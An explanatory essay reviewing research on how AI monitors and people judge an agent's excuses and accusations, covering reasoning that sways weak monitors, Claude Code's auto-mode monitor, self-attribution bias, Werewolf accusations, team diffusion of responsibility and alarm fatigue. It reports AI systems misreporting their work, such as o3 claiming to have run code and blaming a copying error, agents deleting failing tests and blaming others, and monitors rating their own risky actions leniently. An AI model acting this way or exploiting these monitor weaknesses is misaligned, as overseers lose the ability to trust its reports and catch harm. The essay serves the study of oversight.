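A monitor can read a reasoning model's intermediate steps as well as its answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested how a monitor judges those steps. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to favour certain answers, such as a small reward now over a larger one later, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The longer the model had trained, the more often it broke the principles and the more it distorted them in its reasoning to fit its answer. In one case, the principles required the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward, partly on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

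The monitor was a copy of Llama 3 8B without the extra training. It judged each answer twice, once given only the principles and the answer, and once given the reasoning as well. Howe and Carroll counted the answers that it rightly flagged without the reasoning but wrongly approved with it. That count rose during training in all five versions of the experiment.

A more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the agent had trained, so the problem may lie mostly with weak monitors. That would be only partly reassuring, because companies often use small models as monitors to save time and money. A small monitor could pass doubtful cases to a larger one, but Howe and Carroll point out that it wouldn't pass on a case if it found the reasoning convincing.

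The experiment doesn't show that monitors would do better without the reasoning, because the count leaves out any violations that the monitor missed in the answer but caught in the reasoning. The agent also didn't have to explain a contradiction that someone had pointed out. Its reasoning is more like the note the colleague could have sent on Friday, warning that the file was large and might not arrive, than the explanation she gave on Tuesday. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's account of its work can also change AI judges' verdicts when its actions stay the same, but the judges were assessing whether it had completed a task, not whether it had behaved safely.

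### Finding an excuse that nobody offered

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. In its "auto mode", a monitor decides whether potentially risky actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

In most of the misses that the company examined, the monitor recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the monitor treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission.

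In Levine's terms, these actions passed the threshold for suspicion, but the evidence was too weak to pass the threshold for a verdict. The monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's comments on them, so it found the innocent explanation in the record rather than being persuaded by the agent. Similarly, the SEC official could find an innocent explanation in the reply from Barclays without Madoff supplying it.

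Anthropic also tried showing the monitor the agent's messages and the results its tools had returned, and the monitor did worse. The company suggests that the shorter record works better because it is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. Only the second reason concerns excuses, and the comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered.

The monitor works in two stages, and comparing them gives some idea of how reasoning affects its judgement. A quick filter, told to block if in doubt, missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. With both stages, the monitor missed 17% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Reasoning therefore cleared many harmless actions and some dangerous ones. On these figures d′ rises from about 2.9 to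 3.6, so the monitor became better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones as well as more lenient, though 52 dangerous actions are too few for a precise comparison.

AI systems that explain an agent's actions to people may also excuse them. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, attached such explainers to an agent that adjusts electricity generation to German demand. When the agent did something plainly wrong, the explainers rationalised it in 80% to 95% of cases. However, each of the three older models was tested on only 20 cases. A system asked to explain an action may also not interpret that as a request to criticise it.

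Monitors do reject some false claims of permission. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's safety and abilities, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught rare cases in which the model overstated what a user had authorised. The report can't include any false claims that the monitoring accepted, just as the students who kept diaries couldn't record the lies they had believed.

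The alternative to a monitor is often a person who approves nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% refused it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more other requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the gap is very large. But the study measured how often the testers and the monitor noticed a danger, and the monitor's worst mistakes in real use came after it had noticed one.

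### Leniency towards its own work

Some agents have no separate monitor and review their own work. A coding agent, for example, may write a change to a program and then review it, which takes little extra computation because the model has already read the material. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models in this double role, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The models rated how correct or how risky an action was, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.

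The model rated each action in different settings. In the baseline, a user supplied the action in a new conversation. In another, the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own, which Khullar and colleagues call self-attribution bias. Every model showed the bias, though not always on every task. One test used insecure code that models had written after following instructions planted in a project's files. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve such code. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals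 in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Ratings of ordinary code can be checked against the project's tests, which each change either passes or fails. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working code from faulty code. AUROC is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working change higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

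The score was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own earlier output, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one response. The monitor therefore ranked about one pair in 100 wrongly in the first case, eight in the second and eleven in the third. In the experiments with hotel reviews, different instructions mostly changed how readily a model called something a lie. Here the monitor became worse at telling faulty code from working code, because its ratings of faulty code rose more. Requiring a higher rating for approval would not fully fix that.

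Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect. In a new conversation, average ratings of insecure code usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Anthropic reported a similar result in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It asked several Claude models to score how safely an agent had behaved, based on a record that it said came from either Claude or another company's model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the supposed Claude records by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured them more clearly.

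Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code, but more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. The bias weakened in some cases, perhaps because long reasoning made the earlier action look less like the model's own.

Developers could easily overlook this bias because they often test monitors on stored examples from other sources. When a model rated code that another model had written, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented the code as the rating model's own. The bias was therefore strongest when the model had actually produced the action, though ratings also shifted in some computer-use scenarios that the models had not generated.

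Many studies have found that AI judges prefer their own writing to that of other models, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a flaw in experimental design may account for much of this preference. Khullar and colleagues compare ratings of the same action in different settings, so differences in quality can't explain their main result. However, their tasks were short and simple, and they don't know how much the bias matters over a long piece of real work.

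Self-attribution bias differs from the truth-default, though both let a bad action get past the overseer. A listener in the truth-default hasn't considered whether anything is wrong, but here the user has asked the monitor how risky or correct the action is. Often the monitor has no statement to believe, only some code or an email. A general presumption of honesty should also benefit other models' work as much as the monitor's own, but this leniency mostly disappears when the work comes from elsewhere. A closer human parallel, which Khullar and colleagues draw, is the tendency to defend a choice after making it.

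The result also makes it harder to detect collusion, in which an agent and its monitor cooperate against the people in charge. A monitor that underrates the risk of its own earlier actions behaves much like a colluding one, although nothing in these experiments suggests that the models were colluding.

### Believing accusations

A monitor that accepts the statements it reads might flag too little if they excuse an agent's actions, but this is less likely if they accuse someone.

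In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the others are villagers who try to identify them by talking. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, had language models play 200 seven-player games and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They tested 40 versions of openly available models as observers on the villagers' side. Before each message, the observer rated how likely the accuser and the accused were to be wolves, from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After reading it, the observer reported how far each opinion had shifted, also from −3 to +3.

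A direct accusation raised observers' suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. It also made the accuser seem more trustworthy, even if the accuser was a wolf. The next table combines suspicions and accusations, and shows how the shift against the accused depended on what the observer already thought of the accuser.

| Observer's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser was a villager | Accuser was a wolf |
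|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 |

Observers believed a trusted player's accusations about equally whether the player was an honest villager or a wolf. This isn't necessarily a reasoning error, because observers can't see who is a wolf, and even a perfect reasoner would treat a wolf and a villager alike if they had earned the same trust and their messages looked alike. The models found nothing in the messages to tell trusted wolves from trusted villagers, but there may have been little to find. Observers also shifted towards the accusation when they distrusted the accuser, which is harder to defend.

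Larger models were not misled by accusations from wolves they distrusted, but they were still misled by wolves they trusted. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a message from a distrusted wolf slightly lowered suspicion of the accused, by 0.12 points, and raised suspicion of the wolf by 0.47. A message from a trusted wolf still raised suspicion of the accused by one point. Yang and colleagues tested no model above 120 billion parameters and none of the leading closed models, such as Claude or GPT. Werewolf is also an unusual setting, because accusations are constant and everyone knows that some players are lying.

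The same credulity could make a monitor unfair as well as lenient. Suppose two agents work on one program, and the first deletes a failing test and reports that the second did it. A monitor that believes this excuse clears the agent responsible and raises a false alarm about the innocent one. An office would make the same two mistakes if it believed the colleague with the missing figures when she falsely blamed a co-worker instead of the mail server.

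### Leaving problems to someone else

Agents in a team can also let a problem pass without blaming anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to sacrifice to lower the cost.

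Teams usually sacrificed more than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. How a model behaved alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor predictor of how it would behave in another kind of team.

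Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about four points. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained the gap less well.

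The agents that saw a failure and left it alone resemble the auditors who recognised that an uncooperative client was risky and scrutinised it less. Neither case is an example of truth-default, because the overseers noticed the problem. The agents may have had a better reason than the auditors, since developers train them to keep to their instructions, and an agent that freely rewrites other agents' work can also cause harm.

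Most of these agents did the work rather than monitoring it, but some versions of the experiment added reviewers who had to approve each part. Reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. A reviewer might fail because it never sees the problem or because it accepts the programmer's explanation, and the safety scores don't show which.

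The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The safety lead restored much of the testing and repair that teams had neglected. The written requirements barely changed how often teams tested and repaired their work, but seem to have made the agents' separate decisions more cautious. Even with both, teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 remained eight points below a single agent on the news task.

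The figures on ignoring and explaining away problems depend on the judgement of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the agents' records and decided what the agents had done. In three of the four versions of Anthropic's test of favouritism, Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably more lenient towards records it believed Claude had written. If it was also too lenient here, agents explained away more problems than the study reports. This should affect the comparison between teams and single agents less, because Sonnet 4.6 judged both.

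## How do people respond to an AI's excuses and accusations?

When a monitor flags an agent's work, a person often decides what happens next. That person may believe a false explanation from the agent or disbelieve the monitor when it is right. Either mistake lets a bad action through, so human tolerance matters even if the monitor accepts no excuses.

### Believing a machine without thinking about it

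In *Automated Trust*, Levine applies truth-default theory to what AI systems write. On this account, fact-checking is the best way to tell whether information is accurate, but people won't think to do it without a trigger.

A chatbot's answer contains few of the triggers on Levine's list. The chatbot has no obvious motive to lie about the name of a building, and its wrong answers usually sound as confident as its right ones. Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, but the notice applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. Contradictions can still make readers suspicious, but only if they know enough to notice them.

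Even a reader who knows enough to notice a contradiction may explain it away. In *LLM Hallucinations Are Still Absolutely Nuts*, deBoer describes talking with people who were researching a facility he had known decades earlier. They mentioned its "Vance Building", which he had never heard of, but he thought little of it because the site was sprawling and he had been away a long time. He was confused when they asked whether he remembered "the club", and they admitted that they had used Google's Gemini to fill gaps in their research. Gemini had invented details, and deBoer himself had supplied an excuse for the first one before he knew that an AI was involved.

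Mistakes like this can have legal consequences. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a legal case involving Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares.

### When the machine defends itself

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, documented an excuse closer to the colleague's in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). It found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have done things it hadn't done, and defended these claims when users challenged them. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number. The model gave one and said it had tested the number with a Python program, although it had no way to run programs. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error.

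This excuse is much like blaming the mail server, because both claim that the work was done properly and something went wrong before the result arrived. Checking the number reveals the contradiction but doesn't show that the excuse is false, since a copying slip would also produce a wrong number. To show that, someone has to know which tools the model had. A developer can look that up, but an ordinary user may not know that it matters.

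Users also complained about the released version. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Zvi quotes one who objected that o3 tried to slip made-up information into his email drafts. Such complaints show that the problem continued after release, but not how common it was.

In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. When they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept to its conclusion. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the user, suggesting that they had failed to provide any financial data.

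Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because a model that defends a reasonable recommendation isn't making a false excuse. People who ask for a justification should expect to get one. Still, an apology can sound like a concession even when the model has changed nothing, and a tired user may settle for it.

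Other models do the opposite. The small model Ministral accepted most mistaken corrections once a user persisted. Users therefore learn little about whether a model was right from whether it gives way under pressure, and they learn more by checking the claim outside the conversation.

### A false excuse or an honest mistake?

The o3 model's story about a copying slip was false, but by Levine's definition it was deceptive only if the model meant to mislead. Transluce suggested a more innocent cause. The model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had produced the number, it lacked the information to answer. It should have admitted this, but instead it described what a programmer would probably have done, much as the people in the alibi studies filled gaps in their memory with what they usually do.

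That explanation works less well when the facts are still in the model's context. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines emails that AI agents sent to people outside their project, many of which contained false claims. One agent, a Claude Opus model, received a set of notes with every prompt. The notes included both another agent's claim that their work had outside support and Opus's own record of a rejection. AI Digest found no sign in the notes of a plan to deceive, and thought the most obvious explanation was "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. When the agents later promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts, their emails were accurate at first but became less so.

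Missing notes would excuse a model's mistake better than contradictory ones do, but neither shows what the model intended. One useful test would be to check whether its errors tend to make it look better. A model that merely lacks a record of its work should misdescribe its harmless steps about as often as its embarrassing ones. If nearly all the errors are flattering, the pattern has a cause other than forgetting. That cause need not be a plan, since training that rewards a model for seeming to have finished the job could have the same effect.

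The distinction between a mistake and an attempt to mislead hardly matters to someone who only needs a prime number, since the number is wrong either way, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the model's other work. Giving the model a log of its own actions should help with mistakes caused by a missing record, but a model trying to mislead could misreport the log.

### Can an explanation sell a wrong answer?

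In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations make people accept wrong answers. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. To get the explanations, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The explanations for wrong answers were therefore written to justify a given conclusion, as false excuses are.

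| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to match what people would have guessed anyway.

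Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. They slightly raised the share of correct final answers, from about 45% to 48%, while links alone raised it to 53%. But people could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask more questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without any support, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

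Links did better because they led to evidence that Theta hadn't written. Forty-five participants said they rejected its answer when the sources disagreed. But when links came without an explanation, people opened one in only about 28% of cases.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when given these explanations than when given consistent ones or none. This fits Levine's view that contradictions trigger doubt, although the evidence comes from only three questions. Theta also had no chance to explain the contradictions. An experiment that let it do so would come much closer to testing how people respond to an AI's excuse.

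Being able to argue with an AI does not necessarily protect people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model, which could make them more inclined to believe such theories.

### When the machine makes the accusation

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, studied how people respond when an AI accuses someone else of lying. They collected 1,536 statements about weekend plans, half of them false, and offered the writers £2 for a lie that someone believed. They then trained a language model to classify the statements. It was right 67% of the time, but it leaned towards accusation, catching 81% of the lies and wrongly accusing 47% of the honest writers.

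Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned £0.50 if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies, and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group judged without an algorithm, another always saw the algorithm's verdict, and the other two could request the verdict for five pence. In one of these two groups, the researchers refused every request and refunded the money.

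| Who judged | Statements called lies | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People with no algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| People who always saw its verdict | 30% | 56% |
| People who could buy its verdict | 32% | 51% |
| The 31% of that group who bought it | 58% | 58% |
| The algorithm alone | 64% | 67% |

People without the algorithm made few accusations even though they knew that half the statements were lies. People who bought the algorithm's verdict accepted 85% of its accusations and 94% of its "truth" verdicts. These buyers may not have been more suspicious than others to begin with. In the group whose requests the researchers refused, people who had asked for a verdict accused 28% of writers and the others accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

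People who saw the verdict without asking followed 87% of the "truth" verdicts but only 40% of the accusations. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that most of them ignored the algorithm, which would explain the gap without any special reluctance to accept accusations. People who ignore the algorithm and believe most statements will still agree with most of its "truth" verdicts by accident. Suppose that 31% of people respond as the buyers did, accepting 85% of accusations, and the other 69% accuse about 20% of writers whatever the verdict. Together they would accept (0.31 × 85%) + (0.69 × 20%), or about 40%, of the accusations, which matches the observed rate.

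People were more likely to pay for the algorithm's verdict if they thought it was better than they were or better than the average person. How guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation made no clear difference. This is some evidence against another explanation that von Schenk and colleagues consider, that people use an algorithm mainly to avoid blame.

### Do people reject confident accusations?

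*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found the opposite. Its 373 participants each judged ten statements from a collection about events such as an operation or a car accident. About a third of the collection concerned a missed deadline at work, where the writer might have been making an excuse. Each statement came with an invented AI's rating, from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants learned that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and gave their own rating on the same scale.

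Participants' ratings differed more from the AI's when the AI was more confident that a statement was a lie. The average gap grew from 8 points for the least confident accusations to 26 for the most confident with the more accurate AI, and from 6 to 40 with the less accurate one. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people tend to reject confident accusations.

A growing gap doesn't establish that, because a confident AI leaves more room to disagree. Someone who always answered 0 would be about 5 points from a hesitant AI and 45 from a confident one. Adding the published gaps to the midpoint of each confidence band gives participants' own average ratings:

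| AI's rating when it called a statement a lie | Participants' rating (AI right 89% of the time) | Participants' rating (AI right 54% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| About −5 | +3 | +1 |
| About −15 | −3 | +1 |
| About −25 | −10 | −3 |
| About −35 | −9 | −7 |
| About −45 | −19 | −6 |

Confident accusations therefore generally made people more inclined to think a statement was a lie, especially if the AI was accurate. But participants gave less extreme ratings than the AI, both when it confidently called a statement a lie and when it confidently called one true. The headline of Setionago's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (2026), a report on the study's publication in *Computers in Human Behavior*, attributes the resistance to a reluctance to accuse people, but that can't explain the less extreme ratings when the AI called a statement true.

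The evidence for a loss of accuracy is stronger. The better AI had an AUROC of 0.90 by itself, but participants who saw its ratings reached 0.76. With the weaker AI, the figures were 0.54 and 0.57, which is not a reliable difference. Some of the loss probably came from accusations the AI made with low confidence. Loconte and colleagues assigned the AI's confidence at random, so the better AI's least confident accusations were as likely to be right as its most confident ones, yet participants who saw the least confident ones leaned slightly towards belief. Participants couldn't have known that the confidence was random, and a real detector's confidence would usually be informative.

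Overconfidence probably also contributed. Even participants who knew that the AI was right 89% of the time rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, on average. People who thought they were better than the AI tended to depart further from its ratings.

### How both results can hold

Von Schenk and colleagues found that having an algorithm led people to make more accusations than they did without one. In the study by Loconte and colleagues, people who had an AI judged less accurately than the AI alone. The participants in von Schenk's study who always saw the algorithm's verdict showed both effects. They accused more writers than people without the algorithm did, and were right less often than the algorithm was.

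Whether people choose to see an AI's judgment also affects how they respond to it. The people who accepted 85% of accusations had paid to see them, whereas Loconte's participants saw the AI's rating whether they wanted it or not. A person who receives a monitor's flags as part of the job is more like Loconte's participants, and may ignore many of the flags.

Some of that resistance would be sensible outside the laboratory. If 7% of statements are lies, as in the diary study, and a detector correctly classifies 89% of truths and 89% of lies, only 38% of its accusations will be correct. For von Schenk's algorithm, the figure is 11%. Loconte's participants knew the collection contained both truths and lies, but the instructions didn't give the proportions. If they assumed most of the writers were honest, they had reason to discount the AI's accusations.

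People don't always resist an AI's harsh verdicts. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which experts were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision if they thought an AI, rather than a person, had made it, though marking down an essay may feel easier than accusing its author of lying. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* likewise reports that people's acceptance of an AI's moral judgement depends on what the judgement is and on what another evaluator says.

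When a monitor accuses an AI agent, nobody loses a bonus or a reputation for honesty, so people may accept the accusation more easily than one against a person. But they may also want the agent's work finished, which gives them a reason not to stop and investigate, as auditors with difficult clients have. Unlike the writers in these experiments, the agent can also answer the accusation. A person only half convinced by the monitor may then hear a fluent explanation from the agent, and Kim's participants rated such explanations just as highly when they supported a wrong answer.

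## Can a monitor be built to resist excuses?

Telling a monitor to accept fewer excuses is easy, but it makes the monitor more suspicious and no better at distinguishing lies from truths. Levine found that suspicious people catch more lies but also reject more truths. This tradeoff does more harm than good when lies are rare.

### What more suspicion costs

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions, 100 of them deceptive. A monitor catches 90% of the deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then raises 10,089 flags, of which 90 are correct and 9,999 are false alarms. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, finding the 90 deceptive actions takes about 840 hours, or 21 40-hour weeks.

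This is not a bad monitor. Its d′, the measure of discrimination, is 3.6, the same as that of Claude Code's monitor on Anthropic's figures. The table compares it with two other invented monitors:

| Monitor | Deceptive actions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original (d′ = 3.6) | 90 | about 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| More suspicious (d′ = 3.6) | 99 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
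| More discerning (d′ = 5) | 90 | about 100 | nearly 1 in 2 |

Making a monitor more suspicious catches nine more deceptive actions but adds about 90,000 false alarms. If the monitor instead gets better at telling deceptive actions from honest ones, 99% of the false alarms go away, though it catches no additional deceptive actions.

A judge can be very suspicious and still barely able to tell lies from truths. In one of Markowitz and Levine's studies, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. If 7% of statements were lies, its overall accuracy would be (0.07 × 85.8%) + (0.93 × 19.5%), or about 24%, compared with 93% for someone who believed everything. A statement the model called a lie would have a 7.4% chance of being one, compared with 7% for a statement picked at random, so the model's lie judgments would carry almost no information.

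Some real monitors raise far fewer flags than the invented ones. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding agents' runs in about five months. It sent around 1,000 conversations to people as moderately serious, and many of these were the company's own deliberate tests. That is at most one in 10,000, few enough for a team to handle easily. But a monitor that accepted every plausible excuse would also raise few flags, so the low number doesn't show how much this one missed.

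### Why people stop looking at alarms

People who hear too many alarms start to respond late or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 alarms a day for each intensive care patient. It cites studies in which over 80% of alarms needed no action. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described silencing an alarm without checking the patient if the same alarm had kept sounding for days. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm was off.

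Computer security teams also complain about false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied what security analysts think of the alarms their tools produce in *99% False Positives*. With the original monitor in the table, 99% of alarms would also be false.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether alert fatigue comes from being overloaded by alerts or from getting used to a particular alert over time. They studied 112 clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccination. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that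 repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to ignore reminders. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders, but those didn't lose their effect over the months. Both findings support overload more than habituation as the reason clinicians ignore reminders. The results are correlations, however, and the researchers couldn't check which reminders were useful, so a clinician who ignored a repeated one may have been right. The results still suggest that a monitor should report each cause once. If one faulty script damages ten files, the reviewer should see one incident with ten files attached.

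How readily people object may also depend on what they are reviewing. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The difference shows that people who routinely approve one kind of request can still object to another, though it may arise just because plans contain more to disagree with.

A false alarm is less disruptive if no person has to deal with it. When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. A company can therefore use a fairly suspicious monitor. But a retry doesn't show whether the agent's report was honest, and someone who wants to know that still has to investigate.

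### Questions that liars answer differently

A question is diagnostic if liars and honest people tend to answer it differently. "Are you sure you sent it?" is almost useless because both will say yes, and asking may only make the speaker more believable (the probing effect). "What did the error message say?" is much better if the office's mail server always sends one when it rejects a large file. Similarly, a monitor could ask an agent that deleted a failing test which change to the program had made the test obsolete. An honest agent can name a change, which the monitor can then look up.

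The idea is in the title of Levine, Shaw and Shulman's 2010 paper, *Increasing Deception Detection Accuracy with Strategic Questioning*. Levine, Blair and Clare then reported six experiments in *Diagnostic Utility* (2014). In the first three, well-chosen questions raised accuracy above 70% for both students and experienced judges. In the next two, other questions made federal investigators do worse than chance but did not affect students. In the last, accuracy ranged from 32% to 73% across three sets of questions.

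The range is impressive, but half of it is below chance. A badly chosen question can make honest people sound guilty, especially to someone who has learned from experience what guilt sounds like. Gemini tends to label interrogated people as liars, which suggests that a language model could make the same mistake.

The style of questioning made little difference to judges' accuracy in another experiment. Levine, Shulman and colleagues gave 104 people a chance to cheat for a cash prize and then interviewed them in one of four ways. The interviewer accused them, asked without accusing, hinted that evidence might exist, or falsely claimed to have evidence. The 157 other people who watched the recordings were right 72% of the time, or 62% after the researchers removed confessions and adjusted for the share of cheaters.

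In the experiment, 80% of people confessed when confronted with false evidence, and 20% when asked neutral questions. None of the confessions were false, but Kassin and colleagues point out that innocent people sometimes confess to crimes. An AI agent that confesses under pressure may only be agreeing with the questioner, as Ministral did with persistent users.

Skilled interviewers can detect lies very well when they choose their questions as they go. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes an expert who interviewed 33 students and correctly identified every cheat. However, only four had cheated, so believing everyone would have been right 88% of the time. More convincing evidence comes from Levine's review, as reported by Social Science Space, in which interviewers who held back their evidence until the suspect had given an account reached 85%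 accuracy. Their questions worked because they could compare the answers with evidence they already had.

### Details that someone could check

*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies that tried simplifying the judge's task. Some people judged honesty however they liked, while others rated only how detailed a statement was or how many of its details someone could check. The unguided judges did no better than chance, and those who used one good sign did clearly better. Adding more signs made people's judgments less accurate, even when detail was still one of them.

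In one of these studies, four interviewers spoke to 23 honest people and 21 liars and scored each account for detail from 0 to 10. They believed anyone who scored six or more. They were right about 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with about 0.2 for the average person in ordinary lie-detection experiments, so the interviewers had become better at telling liars from honest people, not just more suspicious.

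The method is somewhat resistant to misleading behaviour. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, again found that people were more accurate when they judged only detail, and that watching a video instead of reading a text did not reduce their accuracy. Judges were still somewhat misled when honest speakers looked away and liars held eye contact.

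Unfortunately, the method relies on people finding it hard to make up details and fearing that someone will check them. A language model can produce any number of them. A judge who scored the early o3 model's invented prime-number test for detail would probably have believed it. Looking for verifiable details also hardly helped the models that judged hotel reviews for Markowitz and Levine.

Checking the details avoids this problem. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, distinguishes counting details from considering what each one means and whether it fits the known facts. Levine advises investigating before the interview, checking what can be checked, and revising the judgement as evidence arrives. A monitor that judges each statement only once can't do the last of these.

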